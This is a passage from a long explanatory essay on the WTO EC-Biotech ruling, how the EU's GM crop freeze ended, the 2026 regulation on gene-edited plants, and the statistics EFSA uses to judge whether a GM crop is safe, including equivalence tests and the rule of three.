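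Howse and Horn also thought the panel should have taken the six governments' doubts more seriously. The bans arose from public distrust, but in some cases also from a close re-examination of the quality of the original science. They added that the companies selling GM crops hold much of the knowledge needed to judge the risks and have an interest in playing them down, while a WTO panel cannot summon those companies or make them disclose information. But they conceded that these bans were a difficult case for deference. To win, the EU's trade lawyers would have had to persuade the panel that their own colleagues in Brussels had misjudged the crops' safety.

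### The Cartagena Protocol

The EU's broadest defence was that the panel should read WTO rules in light of other international law. In its first submission, the European Union (2004) relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on the movement of living GMOs between countries, which had come into force in September 2003. The protocol lets an importing country make decisions to avoid or minimise possible harm even when there is no scientific certainty about that harm. It also lets countries review earlier decisions when new information appears.

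The EU used the protocol against several of the complaints. Countries generally have 270 days to make a decision under the protocol, but they can take longer if they ask for more information, and the EU said such requests explained the delays. Argentina and Canada claimed that the EU unlawfully treated GM crops worse than "like" conventional ones. The EU replied that the existence of a separate treaty on GMOs suggested the two were not alike. To defend the safeguard bans, it cited the protocol's guidance that a lack of scientific knowledge or consensus does not necessarily mean a risk is acceptable.

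The panel did not rely on any of this. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for interpreting treaties, requires an interpreter to take account of relevant international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean all the countries bound by the treaty being interpreted, here every WTO member. The protocol had 135 ratifications by early 2007, but many WTO members had not joined, including all three complainants. Canada and Argentina had signed it without ratifying it, and the United States had not signed it.

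Howse and Horn objected that on this reading a panel would hardly ever have to consider another treaty, since few treaties include every WTO member. They thought the wording of the Vienna Convention did not require this result. The phrase "applicable in the relations between" could refer to whether a rule suits the matter in dispute, and a rule that an interpreter takes into account is only one consideration among several. They also pointed out that the SPS Agreement already directs members to base their measures on international standards, including standards that some members had no part in writing. They argued that the panel, by excluding the main treaty on GMOs, risked appearing to side with the exporters in a wider political argument, even though its legal reasoning was not meant to do so.

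The panel's position has considerable merit, however. It asked why a sovereign state would agree to have its treaty obligations altered by rules it had chosen not to accept. That objection is particularly strong here because none of the complainants had ratified the protocol. For the same reason, the panel would not have been obliged to use the protocol even if it had read "the parties" more narrowly, as the countries in the dispute. The panel accepted that it could consult other treaties, as it would a dictionary, to find the ordinary meaning of a word. But according to the World Trade Organization's report of the proceedings, the EU listed provisions of the protocol without explaining how they were relevant to the WTO rules at issue.

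The protocol would in any case have been an uncertain defence for the freeze, because it protects a country that makes a decision under uncertainty, and the EU had stopped making decisions. Its provisions on reviewing old decisions and on gaps in knowledge fit the safeguard bans much better, so the panel's refusal may have weakened the EU's defence of those bans.

The panel was less persuasive on the precautionary principle. The EU claimed that precaution had "by now" become a general principle of international law, which would bind even the complainants, who were not parties to the protocol. The United States replied that precaution was only an "approach", with too many versions to count as a rule. The panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle, called its status unsettled, and said it did not need to resolve the question. Oliva and Zarrilli found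 this reasoning thin, because the panel had already accepted that a general principle of law would be relevant to interpreting the agreement.

### What the panel did not decide

Many people on both sides had hoped the panel would rule on GM food, but it did not examine whether GM crops are safe or whether they are "like" their conventional counterparts. It also did not decide whether governments may require approval before a GM crop goes on sale. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law, notes that the complainants had not challenged that requirement. The EU could therefore keep requiring developers to prove safety, as long as it ruled on their applications.

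The panel's finding of undue delay did not make every freeze unlawful, and some might be justifiable. The Third World Network, a campaign group critical of GM crops, stresses this in its summary of the interim report, which appears as the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*. Under the panel's test, a pause of a few months on one type of crop, while an authority obtained and assessed a specific study, would look very different from a general halt that waited on legislation. *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, from the Global Farmer Network, which favours GM crops, welcomed the same ruling as a defence of science-based regulation.

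The panel also left room for rules with purposes other than safety. It held that a single requirement can serve both a health purpose and another purpose, and that the SPS Agreement covers only the health purpose. A labelling rule meant to give shoppers a choice would not need a risk assessment for that purpose, but it would still have to comply with other WTO agreements. Although Howse and Horn criticised the ruling, they counted this part as progress, because people's objections to a food often combine health fears with ethical or religious concerns that cannot be tested scientifically.

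The panel made no recommendation about the general freeze in its interim report, because the EU had approved a GM product since the case began. In its final report, it asked the EU to bring the freeze into line with its obligations if, and to the extent that, the freeze had not already ended. The EU also had to bring the stalled applications and the safeguard bans into compliance. The bans were harder to fix because the Commission could not lift a national ban by itself.

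Some European governments and campaign groups urged the Commission to appeal, but neither it nor the complainants did. The Appellate Body therefore never reviewed the panel's treatment of the Cartagena Protocol. WTO members adopted the panel's report on 21 November 2006, according to the WTO's one-page case summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

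## 2004 to 2026: how the freeze ended

The EU had been approving GM products again for two and a half years when WTO members adopted the panel's report in November 2006. Those approvals let companies import GM food and animal feed, but most of the continent stayed closed to planting GM crops, for reasons that in the end had little to do with safety.

### Bt11 sweet maize

In February 1999, four months before the Luxembourg declarations, Novartis, whose seed business later became part of Syngenta, applied to sell Bt11 sweet maize as food. Dutch assessors concluded in May 2000 that it was as safe as ordinary sweet maize. Other governments objected, and in April 2002 the EU's Scientific Committee on Food agreed with the Dutch, according to the *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004*. The application did not come to a vote for another 20 months.

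Scott's *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet* reports how each government voted in committee that December. *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004), the Commission's press release on the approval, republished by Times Higher Education, lists the votes of agriculture ministers the following April. The totals in brackets use the voting weights of the time.

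| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 8 December 2003 | Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, UK (33) | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal (29) | Belgium, Germany, Italy (25) |
| Council, 26 April 2004 | Finland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden, UK (35) | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal (29) | Belgium, Germany, Spain (23) |

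Neither camp came close to the 62 votes that an approval or a formal rejection required.

The Commission approved the maize on 19 May 2004. Its decision records that it submitted a proposal to the Council on 4 February 2004 and that the Council did not act within its three months. Six governments had voted against the maize, but they were too few to stop the Commission. CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop* contradicts the decision, reporting that governments had until the end of April to object, that none did, and that the maize was cleared automatically.

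The evidence on Bt11 had hardly changed since 2002. France's food safety agency raised concerns in November 2003, and the Commission dismissed them as adding nothing new to the science. But the law changed when the labelling and traceability rules took effect on 18 April 2004, eight days before ministers voted, and the Commission was now willing to use a power it had not used throughout the freeze.

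Five governments had made those rules their condition in 1999, but only Italy voted for the maize once the rules were in force. Denmark, France, Greece and Luxembourg still voted no. Either these four already had other objections in 1999, or they had found new ones since. If the Commission had waited until they were satisfied, the freeze would have continued.

The approval was also small. Europeans had been importing grain from Bt11 maize since 1998 and eating it as oil, flour, syrup and snacks. The 2004 decision added fresh and canned sweet corn for ten years, under a label reading "genetically modified sweet maize", but did not allow planting. Johan Vanhemelrijck of the industry association EuropaBio called it "a step forward, but not really a very big one" (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*).

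### Approval by default

Bt11 set the pattern for what followed. Governments still vote on each GM product, and the vote still settles almost nothing.

Since 2011, a Commission draft that fails in the first committee has gone to an Appeal Committee instead of to ministers in the Council. Officials from the national governments vote again there. A qualified majority now requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the Appeal Committee reaches no such majority for or against the draft, the Commission may adopt it.

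The number of approvals has grown steadily under this arrangement. The EU counted 17 between August 2003 and February 2008, according to a WTO summary of that month's meeting on disputes, and 34 by the end of 2010, according to the WTO's *EC — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2010). In a 2015 review, the Commission acknowledged that it had adopted every approval of GM food and feed under the 2003 law without a supporting opinion from the governments' committee. Lawmakers had meant this route for exceptional cases.

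Deadlock was still the norm in the summer of 2026. The EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026) reports on two batches of products. On 2 June the Appeal Committee voted on draft decisions that included a new GM maize and renewals for a soybean and another maize. It delivered "no opinion", and the Commission adopted the decisions on 29 June. On 10 June the first committee voted on two more soybeans and a maize renewal, again with no opinion. The Appeal Committee deadlocked over the same three products on 15 July, which left the decisions to the Commission.

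Most of the wait for the new maize in the June batch, which combines three modified lines, came before EFSA published its opinion. The application's EFSA number dates from 2022, and the opinion came out in December 2025. The political stage, from opinion to approval, then took about half a year. The European Parliament objected to this maize, but its objections do not bind the Commission. It passed 36 such resolutions against GM products in its 2014–2019 term and 38 in the next (European Parliament, 2026).

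In a 2017 study of approval times in the United States and the EU, Smart, Blum and Wesseler found that an EU approval took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years, between 1996 and 2015. The American average for 1998 to 2015 was longer, at 2,467 days, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the American count starts with the first field trial, while the European one starts when the company applies.

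The voting stage is short by comparison. The Commission put a GM sugar beet and a maize renewal to the first committee on 14 October 2025 and to the Appeal Committee on 28 November, and adopted both decisions on 27 February 2026, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting* (2026). That took 136 days. The last 91 are hard to explain, because they came after the final vote, when only the Commission's decision remained. Two maize products in the previous winter took 138 days from first vote to approval, by the dates in EEAS's *Dispute Settlement Body meeting, 25 April 2025* (2025).

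Deadlock suits many governments. European livestock farms depend on imported soy, much of it GM, and a government that votes no or abstains can keep those imports while telling its voters that Brussels approved them. The Commission has grown tired of taking the blame. In 2017 it proposed ignoring abstentions when counting votes in the Appeal Committee and publishing how each country voted, but the proposal never became law.

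Approval in this system usually depends on the rule for a tied or inconclusive vote. If deadlock had meant refusal, the same votes would have kept most of these products out for twenty years.

### A dispute that never closed

The EU had to comply with the panel's ruling within a "reasonable period of time". When that period ran out in January 2008, the United States asked the WTO for permission to retaliate against European exports. Canada and Argentina extended the deadline and kept talking.

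The American request to retaliate went to arbitration, but within weeks both sides asked the arbitrator to stop work. They had agreed that retaliation could follow only after a compliance panel decided whether the EU was still breaking the rules. The United States never took the case to one, and the request has been on hold since February 2008.

By the WTO's meeting that month, the American complaint had moved beyond the freeze itself to delayed applications and national bans. According to the WTO summary, the United States said that more than 40 applications were still waiting, one for over ten years, that some of the national bans the panel had ruled against remained in force, and that more governments had copied them. France had just announced a ban on the only GM crop that European farmers grew commercially. The EU replied that later events had made almost all the bans in the original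 case moot, and that it was examining Austria's evidence for the main one left.

Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010. Neither obtained a change in EU law, but both agreed to regular talks with the EU on agricultural biotechnology. This suited exporters whose main products were by then entering the EU market.

The United States did not settle, so the EU still files a status report for each regular meeting of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, where members discuss rulings that a losing country has yet to carry out. The October 2017 report was addendum 115, according to *U.S. Statements at the October 23, 2017, DSB Meeting* (2017). By July 2026 the number had reached 210.

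The United States and the EU now repeat the same positions. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the December 19, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025), the United States complained that the Commission had granted only five approvals that year and that several products were still waiting after a "no opinion" vote. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it reported two approvals so far in 2026, objected again to "undue delays", and asked the EU to approve every product that had completed EFSA's assessment. The EU begins each reply by saying that the WTO's rulings do not cover its approval system, then lists its latest decisions.

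The EU is right about the 2006 ruling, since the complainants had never challenged the approval law. But this does not answer the American complaint, because the SPS Agreement forbids undue delay in every approval procedure, regardless of what an earlier panel ruled on. A three-month wait after the last vote is at least questionable under that test. To get a ruling, the United States would have to bring a new case about new delays. In almost twenty years it has not done so, and has instead complained once a month.

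### Cultivation

The Commission tried repeatedly to make governments lift their safeguard bans, but it lost the votes. In June 2005 environment ministers rejected eight proposals to end bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg. They also rejected proposals to end Austria's bans in December 2006 and Hungary's in February 2007. In March 2009, 22 of the 27 governments voted to let Austria and Hungary keep their bans on growing MON810, an insect-resistant maize from the American company Monsanto.

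These were qualified majorities, which opponents of GM imports have never assembled. Governments that accepted GM feed imports would not force another country to allow GM cultivation. The most the Commission achieved was in 2008, when it ordered Austria to allow the import and processing of two GM maize varieties but left the cultivation bans in place.

In 2011 the Court of Justice held that a country wanting to suspend cultivation of MON810, a GM maize, under the EU's emergency rules had to show urgency and a clear and serious risk. France's highest administrative court struck down the French ban that November and its replacement in 2013. The government issued a new ban after each ruling, and in 2014 the French parliament banned the cultivation of GM maize by statute.

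New crops for planting fared no better. In 2001, the seed company Pioneer applied for approval to grow 1507, a maize that resists insects and tolerates a herbicide. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005, but the Commission did not put the maize to a committee vote until 2009. The committee gave no opinion, and the Commission then failed to send its proposal to the Council. Pioneer sued, and in September 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission's failure to act was unlawful.

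The Commission then sent the proposal to the member governments. In February 2014, 19 of them opposed maize 1507, five supported it and four abstained. The opponents still fell short of a qualified majority, because Germany abstained and Britain and Spain voted in favour. The rules that applied to this application obliged the Commission to approve the maize, but it didn't. Another round of votes in 2017 again produced no qualified majority for or against, and the Commission again did not approve it. The freeze on new crops for planting thus outlasted the freeze on imports, and it worked in much the same way, with no decision despite a favourable scientific opinion.

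Amflora, a potato that the German company BASF modified to make starch for industry, did briefly win approval. BASF applied in 1996, and the Commission approved the potato in March 2010, after asking EFSA more than once whether the antibiotic-resistance gene it carried was safe. Hungary challenged the approval, and the General Court annulled it on procedural grounds in December 2013. After receiving EFSA's last opinion, the Commission had rewritten the reasoning for its decision but had not put the new version back to the governments for a vote. BASF had abandoned the potato in Europe nearly two years before the ruling.

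The Commission had lost two court cases, one for refusing to advance an application and the other for advancing one too quickly. Neither court ruled on whether the crop was safe.

Directive 2015/412 broke this impasse by letting governments keep GM crops out of their fields without proving that the crops were unsafe, which they had spent 15 years trying to do. While an application or renewal is pending, a government can ask the company to exclude the country's territory from the approval, without giving a reason. If the company refuses, or if the EU has already approved the crop, the government can ban cultivation on grounds such as land use, farm policy, economic effects or keeping GM material out of other crops. It may not rely on an environmental argument that conflicts with EFSA's assessment.

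The directive also gave governments until October 2015 to opt out of crops that the EU had already approved or was then considering. Seventeen countries did: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovenia. So did Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which were then still in the EU. The seventeen include all five countries whose governments had called for a suspension in 1999. Monsanto did not contest the requests for MON810, since it had little to gain from selling seed where the crop was unwelcome.

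The only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially is MON810, a maize that the EU approved in April 1998, before the freeze began. It is grown in Spain and, to a much smaller extent, in Portugal. Spain's crop peaked at about 137,000 hectares in 2013 and had fallen to about 46,000 by 2023. No GM crop approved since the freeze began is now grown commercially in the EU, so by that measure the freeze has not ended.

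### Gene-edited plants and the 2018 ruling

The law that came out of the freeze was written for plants carrying genes from other species. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, sometimes by a single letter, without leaving foreign DNA behind. The EU's legal term for these tools is new genomic techniques, or NGTs.

Whether such plants needed approval as GMOs depended on an exemption in Directive 2001/18. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have treated seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the useful ones. The directive exempted this method, called mutagenesis, from its safety assessment. In July 2018, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups, the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared or been mostly developed since 2001.

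Many plant scientists thought it absurd that a breeder who changed a single chosen letter of a plant's DNA had to go through the full safety procedure, while one who caused random mutations across it needed no safety assessment. But the Court's reasoning was narrower than its critics allowed. The directive justified the exemption for older methods by their long safety record, which gene editing lacked. That record counted as proof of safety, so developers using methods without one had to provide other evidence.

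The ruling was also hard to enforce, because an edited plant can have exactly the same DNA as one that arose by natural mutation, and then no laboratory test can tell them apart. A 2021 Commission study emphasized this problem and concluded that the GMO law was not fit for such plants, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

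The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 4 December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. Two weeks later, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia withheld their support, as GMWatch (2025) reported. The 18 other governments represent about two-thirds of the EU's population, barely above the 65% they needed, so a country the size of the Czech Republic could have blocked the deal by withdrawing its support. The Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026.

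### What counts as a category 1 plant

Regulation 2026/1388 divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have occurred in nature or come from conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GMO rules, including the safety assessment. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need approval. Plants that carry genes from species they cannot be crossed with stay under the old law.

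To qualify for category 1, a plant's changes must fall within these limits:

| Type of change | Limit |
|---|---|
| DNA letters (nucleotides) substituted or inserted by targeted editing | No more than 20 in each change |
| DNA letters deleted | Any number |
| Targeted edits within one protein-coding sequence | No more than three |
| DNA inserted from the breeders' gene pool, meaning the species itself and others it can be crossed with | Any length in one continuous piece, as long as it does not interrupt one of the plant's genes, unless breeders' plants already contain the resulting combination |
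| All changes together | No more than 20 for each copy of the basic genome |

The last limit rises with the number of genome copies a plant has. Maize has two, so it can carry up to 40 changes, while bread wheat has six and can carry up to 120. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example of an edited plant. The higher limit matters for such a product because wheat has many gluten genes to disable.

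A plant that meets every limit still goes into category 2 if its developer edited it to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide. The Parliament asked for these exclusions, according to the news site EUbusiness. They cover the two traits that dominated the GM crops of the 1990s. In the regulation, lawmakers reasoned that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or more spraying, and that insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. But they also acknowledged that the weed problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique", and conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant plants don't go into category 2.

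The developer bears the burden of proof for category 1 status, and the standard is unusually clear. The developer must submit the plant's DNA sequence and other studies to show that the plant is within the limits and contains no leftover foreign DNA. It must also declare that it did not intend either excluded trait and provide scientific evidence linking the edits to the traits it did intend. If the developer applies before selling the product, EFSA has 30 working days from receiving the request to state whether the plant qualifies, and the Commission has 30 more to prepare a decision. If the developer wants to run field trials first, it applies to a national authority, which also has 30 working days to report. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and they must give reasons that relate to the criteria.

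A company can check whether a plant meets this standard by counting nucleotides, whereas the 1990 directive left "safe" undefined. But the check proves only that the plant resembles a conventional one. Lawmakers decided in advance that plants within the limits carry risks comparable to those of conventional plants, and no one has to test that judgement for each new plant.

### The objections

Critics object most to that shortcut. GMWatch reported that the campaign group Save Our Seeds said governments wanted to release "untested and unlabelled" plants. In a press release published by EUbusiness as *New GMOs* (2026), Friends of the Earth Europe said the Parliament had excluded the new plants from all safety checks, traceability and labelling. It said companies could sell them indefinitely without monitoring, and nobody would be accountable for any harm.

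Some of this is wrong. Category 2 plants keep their safety assessment, labels and traceability. However, authorities can waive the monitoring plan, and an approval normally has no time limit after its first renewal. Category 1 plants remain subject to the laws that cover conventional crops, including environmental liability and emergency powers over unsafe food. If an edit significantly changes a food's nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the food needs a separate risk assessment under the EU's rules on novel foods.

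The critics have a stronger case on labels. Seed from category 1 plants must be marked "NGT-1", and a public database will list every approved plant, so farmers can avoid them. Organic farmers may not use them at all. But food made from these plants, such as bread, will not carry the mark. From 1999, governments kept GM crops off the market until the law guaranteed shoppers that information. The national opt-outs from cultivation also do not cover category 1 plants.

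The scientific objection is to the limits themselves. In 2023 the French food safety agency Anses argued that the criteria in the Commission's original proposal lacked a sound scientific basis, because the number and size of changes to a plant's DNA are a poor guide to their effects. Changing a single letter can disable a gene, even though changing a hundred may have no effect. EFSA replied in 2024 that the limits described the range of changes that conventional breeding already produces, and that the proposal did not use them to measure risk. It considered plants within that range no riskier than conventional ones. This answer is persuasive for single edits of a familiar kind, but less so for a plant with dozens of deliberate edits that work together, which conventional breeding could produce in principle but is very unlikely to.

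Friends of the Earth also fears that large seed companies will use patents to lock out smaller breeders. The regulation addresses this mostly by requiring a company to disclose the patents it knows of that cover its plant, but nobody verifies the disclosure. The Commission must also study the effects of patenting a year after the first products reach the market and propose further rules if it finds serious problems.

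The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, because the Commission needs time to set the rules on what a company must submit to prove category 1 status. The Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules those rules for early 2028, with EFSA's detailed guidance to follow. Until the regulation applies, according to the Commission, edited plants remain subject to the existing GMO rules, which the Court of Justice applied to them in 2018.

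## 2001 to 2026: what counted as proof that a GM crop was safe

A developer of a category 1 gene-edited plant will be able to prove its case by counting changes to the plant's DNA. Developers of ordinary GM crops must meet a vaguer standard under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003), which took effect as the freeze ended. GM food must not harm people, animals or the environment, and it must not mislead consumers. It also must not differ so much from the food it replaces that eating it as part of a normal diet would leave people worse nourished. The EU may approve a product only if the applicant has "adequately and sufficiently demonstrated" that it meets these conditions.

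The wording keeps the burden of proof on the developer, as the 1990 directive did, but barely describes the standard of proof. It gives no figure for how rare a harm must be or how certain anyone must be of its absence. Taken literally, its ban on adverse effects is as impossible to satisfy as the "no adverse effect" condition in the German-backed declaration of 1999. The words "adequately and sufficiently" soften the ban by requiring only evidence that the assessors find convincing. The standard used in practice therefore comes from EFSA's guidance and the Commission's implementing rules, both of which have become more demanding since 2003.

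Under a 1997 law on novel foods, a company only had to notify the authorities of a food that was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. European Union lawmakers abolished this route for GM foods in the 2003 regulation. In its preamble, they called substantial equivalence "a key step" in assessing a GM food, but not a safety assessment in itself. The 2026 law on gene-edited plants brought back a similar route for those in category 1.

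### What a developer has to submit

Toxicologists can test a food additive by feeding animals large doses of it. They can't do the same with maize, because it contains thousands of substances and a rat that ate little else would become malnourished. Most ordinary crops never went through a safety assessment, and people trust them because they have eaten them for generations.

EFSA's assessors use that record as their baseline. They compare the GM crop with a conventional counterpart, which the regulation defines as a similar food made without genetic modification that has "a well-established history of safe use". The counterpart is usually a plant with nearly the same genes, minus the inserted ones. If the two plants match in everything except the intended trait, the assessors can concentrate on that trait. This method can show that a GM maize is about as safe as other maize, but it can miss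 a change in a substance that nobody measured.

Monsanto's soybean MON 87751, which makes two Bt proteins that kill caterpillars, is a typical case. The company first had to report how many copies of the inserted DNA the plant carries, where they sit, whether they interrupt one of the plant's own genes, and whether they stay stable across generations. It also had to measure how much of the new proteins the plant makes.

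Monsanto then grew the soybean in field trials alongside its counterpart and a set of commercial varieties. EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 87751 for food and feed uses* lists the traits the company recorded in the 2012 season, including plant height, days to flowering, pod shattering, seed weight and yield. The GM soybean differed significantly from its counterpart in several traits, such as flowering time and how readily the plants fell over. Neither difference is a health risk, but assessors look at such traits because an unexpected change may mean the inserted DNA has disturbed something else in the plant.

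Laboratories analyse the harvested crop for protein, fats, fibre, vitamins, minerals and natural toxins. The developer compares the structure of each new protein with the structures of known toxins and allergens, tests how quickly digestive fluids break it down, and may feed the purified protein to rodents in large doses. If a protein resembles an allergen, researchers can test it against blood serum from people with that allergy.

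The environmental part of the file depends on the proposed use. For an imported soybean, the main question is what happens if beans spill from a lorry and sprout. For a crop that farmers will plant, the developer also has to assess whether its genes could spread and whether it could harm insects other than the target pests, as the 1990 directive required, and whether pests could evolve resistance.

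EFSA is supposed to try to give its opinion within six months of a valid application, but it gets extra time whenever it asks the developer for more information. This helps explain the long waits before a product reaches a vote.

### Why a weak study can look like proof of safety

Field trials and laboratory analyses produce dozens of measurements, and no two plots of soybeans give identical results, so someone has to decide which differences matter. For years many developers used a difference test, which assumes that the GM crop and its counterpart are the same unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

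This is a sensible way to look for evidence of harm but a poor way to prove safety. A small or careless trial produces noisy data, so the developer can report "no significant difference" because the trial was too weak to detect one.

An equivalence test reverses the difference test's starting assumption that the true difference, Δ, is zero. The analyst first chooses equivalence limits, set at the largest acceptable difference, L, and assumes that the true difference is at least that big (|Δ| ≥ L). The developer has to supply data good enough to reject that assumption.

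Suppose a GM maize appears to contain 10% more of a vitamin than its counterpart, and the limits are 20% either way. The table shows two trials with this same 10% difference, one of which had four times as many plots as the other. The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, and quadrupling the plots roughly halves its width.

| | Small trial | Large trial |
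|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | −5% to +25% | +2.5% to +17.5% |
| Difference test | No significant difference, because the interval includes zero | Significant difference |
| Equivalence test | Equivalence not shown, because the interval extends beyond 20% | Equivalence shown |

A developer does better with the small trial if judged only on differences, but with the larger one under the equivalence test. The choice of test can therefore shift the burden of proof. Even when the law places that burden on developers, a regulator can relieve them of much of it by accepting "no significant difference" as proof of safety.

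EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) acknowledged this problem. According to the opinion, missing a real difference is the more serious mistake in safety testing, yet a conventional difference test directly controls only the risk of a false alarm. Ignoring the risk of a missed difference could give "an erroneous indication of safety". EFSA's panel wanted trials with at least 80% statistical power, meaning at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of a specified size. The biostatistician Irwin Bross had argued in 1985 that safety is much harder to prove than hazard. In these trials, a single clear difference can establish a possible hazard, but a claim of safety needs a trial sensitive enough to have found the hazard if it existed.

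### How EFSA combined the two tests

An equivalence test needs a limit on how much two products can differ. Drug regulators require the amounts of two versions of a medicine that reach the blood to be within a factor of 1.25 of each other, but nobody had agreed on a comparable limit for crop nutrients such as the niacin in maize. Some researchers had used 20% for everything, which was arbitrary because some nutrients vary much more than others between ordinary varieties.

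The solution came from *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (van der Voet, Perry and colleagues, 2011), a paper that grew out of an EFSA group's work. Developers would plant several commercial varieties in the same fields as the GM crop and its counterpart, and the spread among those varieties would set the limits for equivalence. Analysts would then test every characteristic of the GM crop for difference from the counterpart and for equivalence to the commercial varieties. Each characteristic would go into one of four categories, from equivalence to non-equivalence.

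The paper tried this on 53 characteristics of a real GM maize, which it did not identify. The maize differed significantly from its counterpart in 23 of them, by between −13% and +14%. At the confidence level used, chance alone would produce about five such differences, so most of the 23 were probably real. The equivalence tests gave a calmer picture:

| Result | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Equivalence shown | 44 |
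| Equivalence more likely than not | 5 |
| Non-equivalence more likely than not | 2 |
| Non-equivalence shown | 0 |
| No proper conclusion, because the trial detected no variation among the commercial varieties | 2 |

Of the 23 significant differences, 20 were in characteristics for which the trial had shown equivalence. In those characteristics, the maize differed from its closest relative but was still within the range of maize people already ate.

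The two doubtful results were for palmitic acid, a common fat, and niacin, a vitamin. Palmitic acid was unusually high in the counterpart too, so genetic modification was an unlikely cause. Niacin was 24% below the average of the commercial varieties and 13% below the counterpart, so it was more likely to be an unintended effect of the modification. The paper called for further evaluation of both.

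Van der Voet and colleagues acknowledged that the limits describe natural variation and "are not true safety limits". A vitamin level can fall outside the range of six commercial varieties without harming anyone. The method also widens the limits to allow for error, because a handful of varieties gives only a rough estimate of the full range. This gives weak trials back some of their advantage, since using fewer varieties makes the limits wider and the test easier to pass. EFSA responded by setting minimum requirements for the design of the trials.

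A strict test can also fail ordinary plants. In simulated trials with eight sites and six commercial varieties, the strict version of the equivalence test found a GM plant drawn from the normal range to be equivalent on any one characteristic only about 77% of the time. Across 53 characteristics, such a plant would fail on about twelve. If EFSA had demanded proof of equivalence for every characteristic, almost nothing would have passed. The middle categories are useful for this reason, but they leave much to the assessors' judgement.

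Van der Voet and colleagues noted that the officials who decide which risks to accept, not statisticians, should decide how confident assessors must be before accepting equivalence. In its opinion, EFSA considered comparing the loss from approving a crop that is not equivalent with the loss from blocking one that is, but put that outside the scope of risk assessment. The 2003 regulation does not make the comparison either. A conventional 5% error rate ended up setting the standard of proof in place of a political decision.

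Seed companies disliked the method. Ward, Nemeth and colleagues (2012) wrote on behalf of Syngenta, Monsanto, BASF, Pioneer, Dow and Bayer in *Comments on the paper "A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences"*. They agreed that assessors should take account of variation among commercial crops, but called the proposed statistics "fundamentally flawed". EFSA kept the method, and its later opinions routinely apply both tests. For example, the developer of the herbicide-tolerant soybean in EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified soybean SYHT0H2 for food and feed uses* measured twelve traits in the field. Six varied too little for formal analysis. The other six showed no significant differences in unsprayed plants, but sprayed plants differed in how many seedlings came up and survived.

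Experience since then suggests that the difference test mostly creates extra work. Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues (2023) found in *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* that assessors could discount most significant differences because the values were still within the range of the commercial varieties. They argued for focusing on equivalence, which could make field trials more efficient. That would be a reasonable simplification for food safety, although the difference test is still better at detecting unintended effects of a modification.

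### What a trial with no harm can prove

Composition tests compare averages, so they reveal little about a rare harm that affects only a few individuals. Detecting such a harm requires exposing many animals or people and counting the injuries. The best possible result is zero injuries, and a simple calculation from the number exposed shows how common the harm could still be.

Let p be the chance that a food harms any one animal. Each animal escapes harm with probability 1 − p, so all n animals escape with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

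p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true risk were any higher, a trial of that size would have harmed at least one animal more than 95% of the time. For a large trial of n animals, this upper limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

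With 20 animals, the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 14% on the risk of harm. If a food poisoned one rat in eight, a trial of this size would still end with no poisoned rats about 7% of the time. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, a researcher would need about three million animals, none of them harmed. Even a risk that small would harm about 450 people if everyone in the EU ate the food.

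Real studies detect harm less reliably than the formula suggests, because it assumes that the researcher would recognise the harm and that nothing else causes it. If one rat in five develops tumours in old age anyway, it is far harder to detect that a food causes tumours in a few more. The formula also covers only the conditions of the trial, so a 90-day study of 20 healthy rats provides no direct evidence about children or forty years of exposure. The same limit applies to any run of independent trials without a failure, including tests of an AI model.

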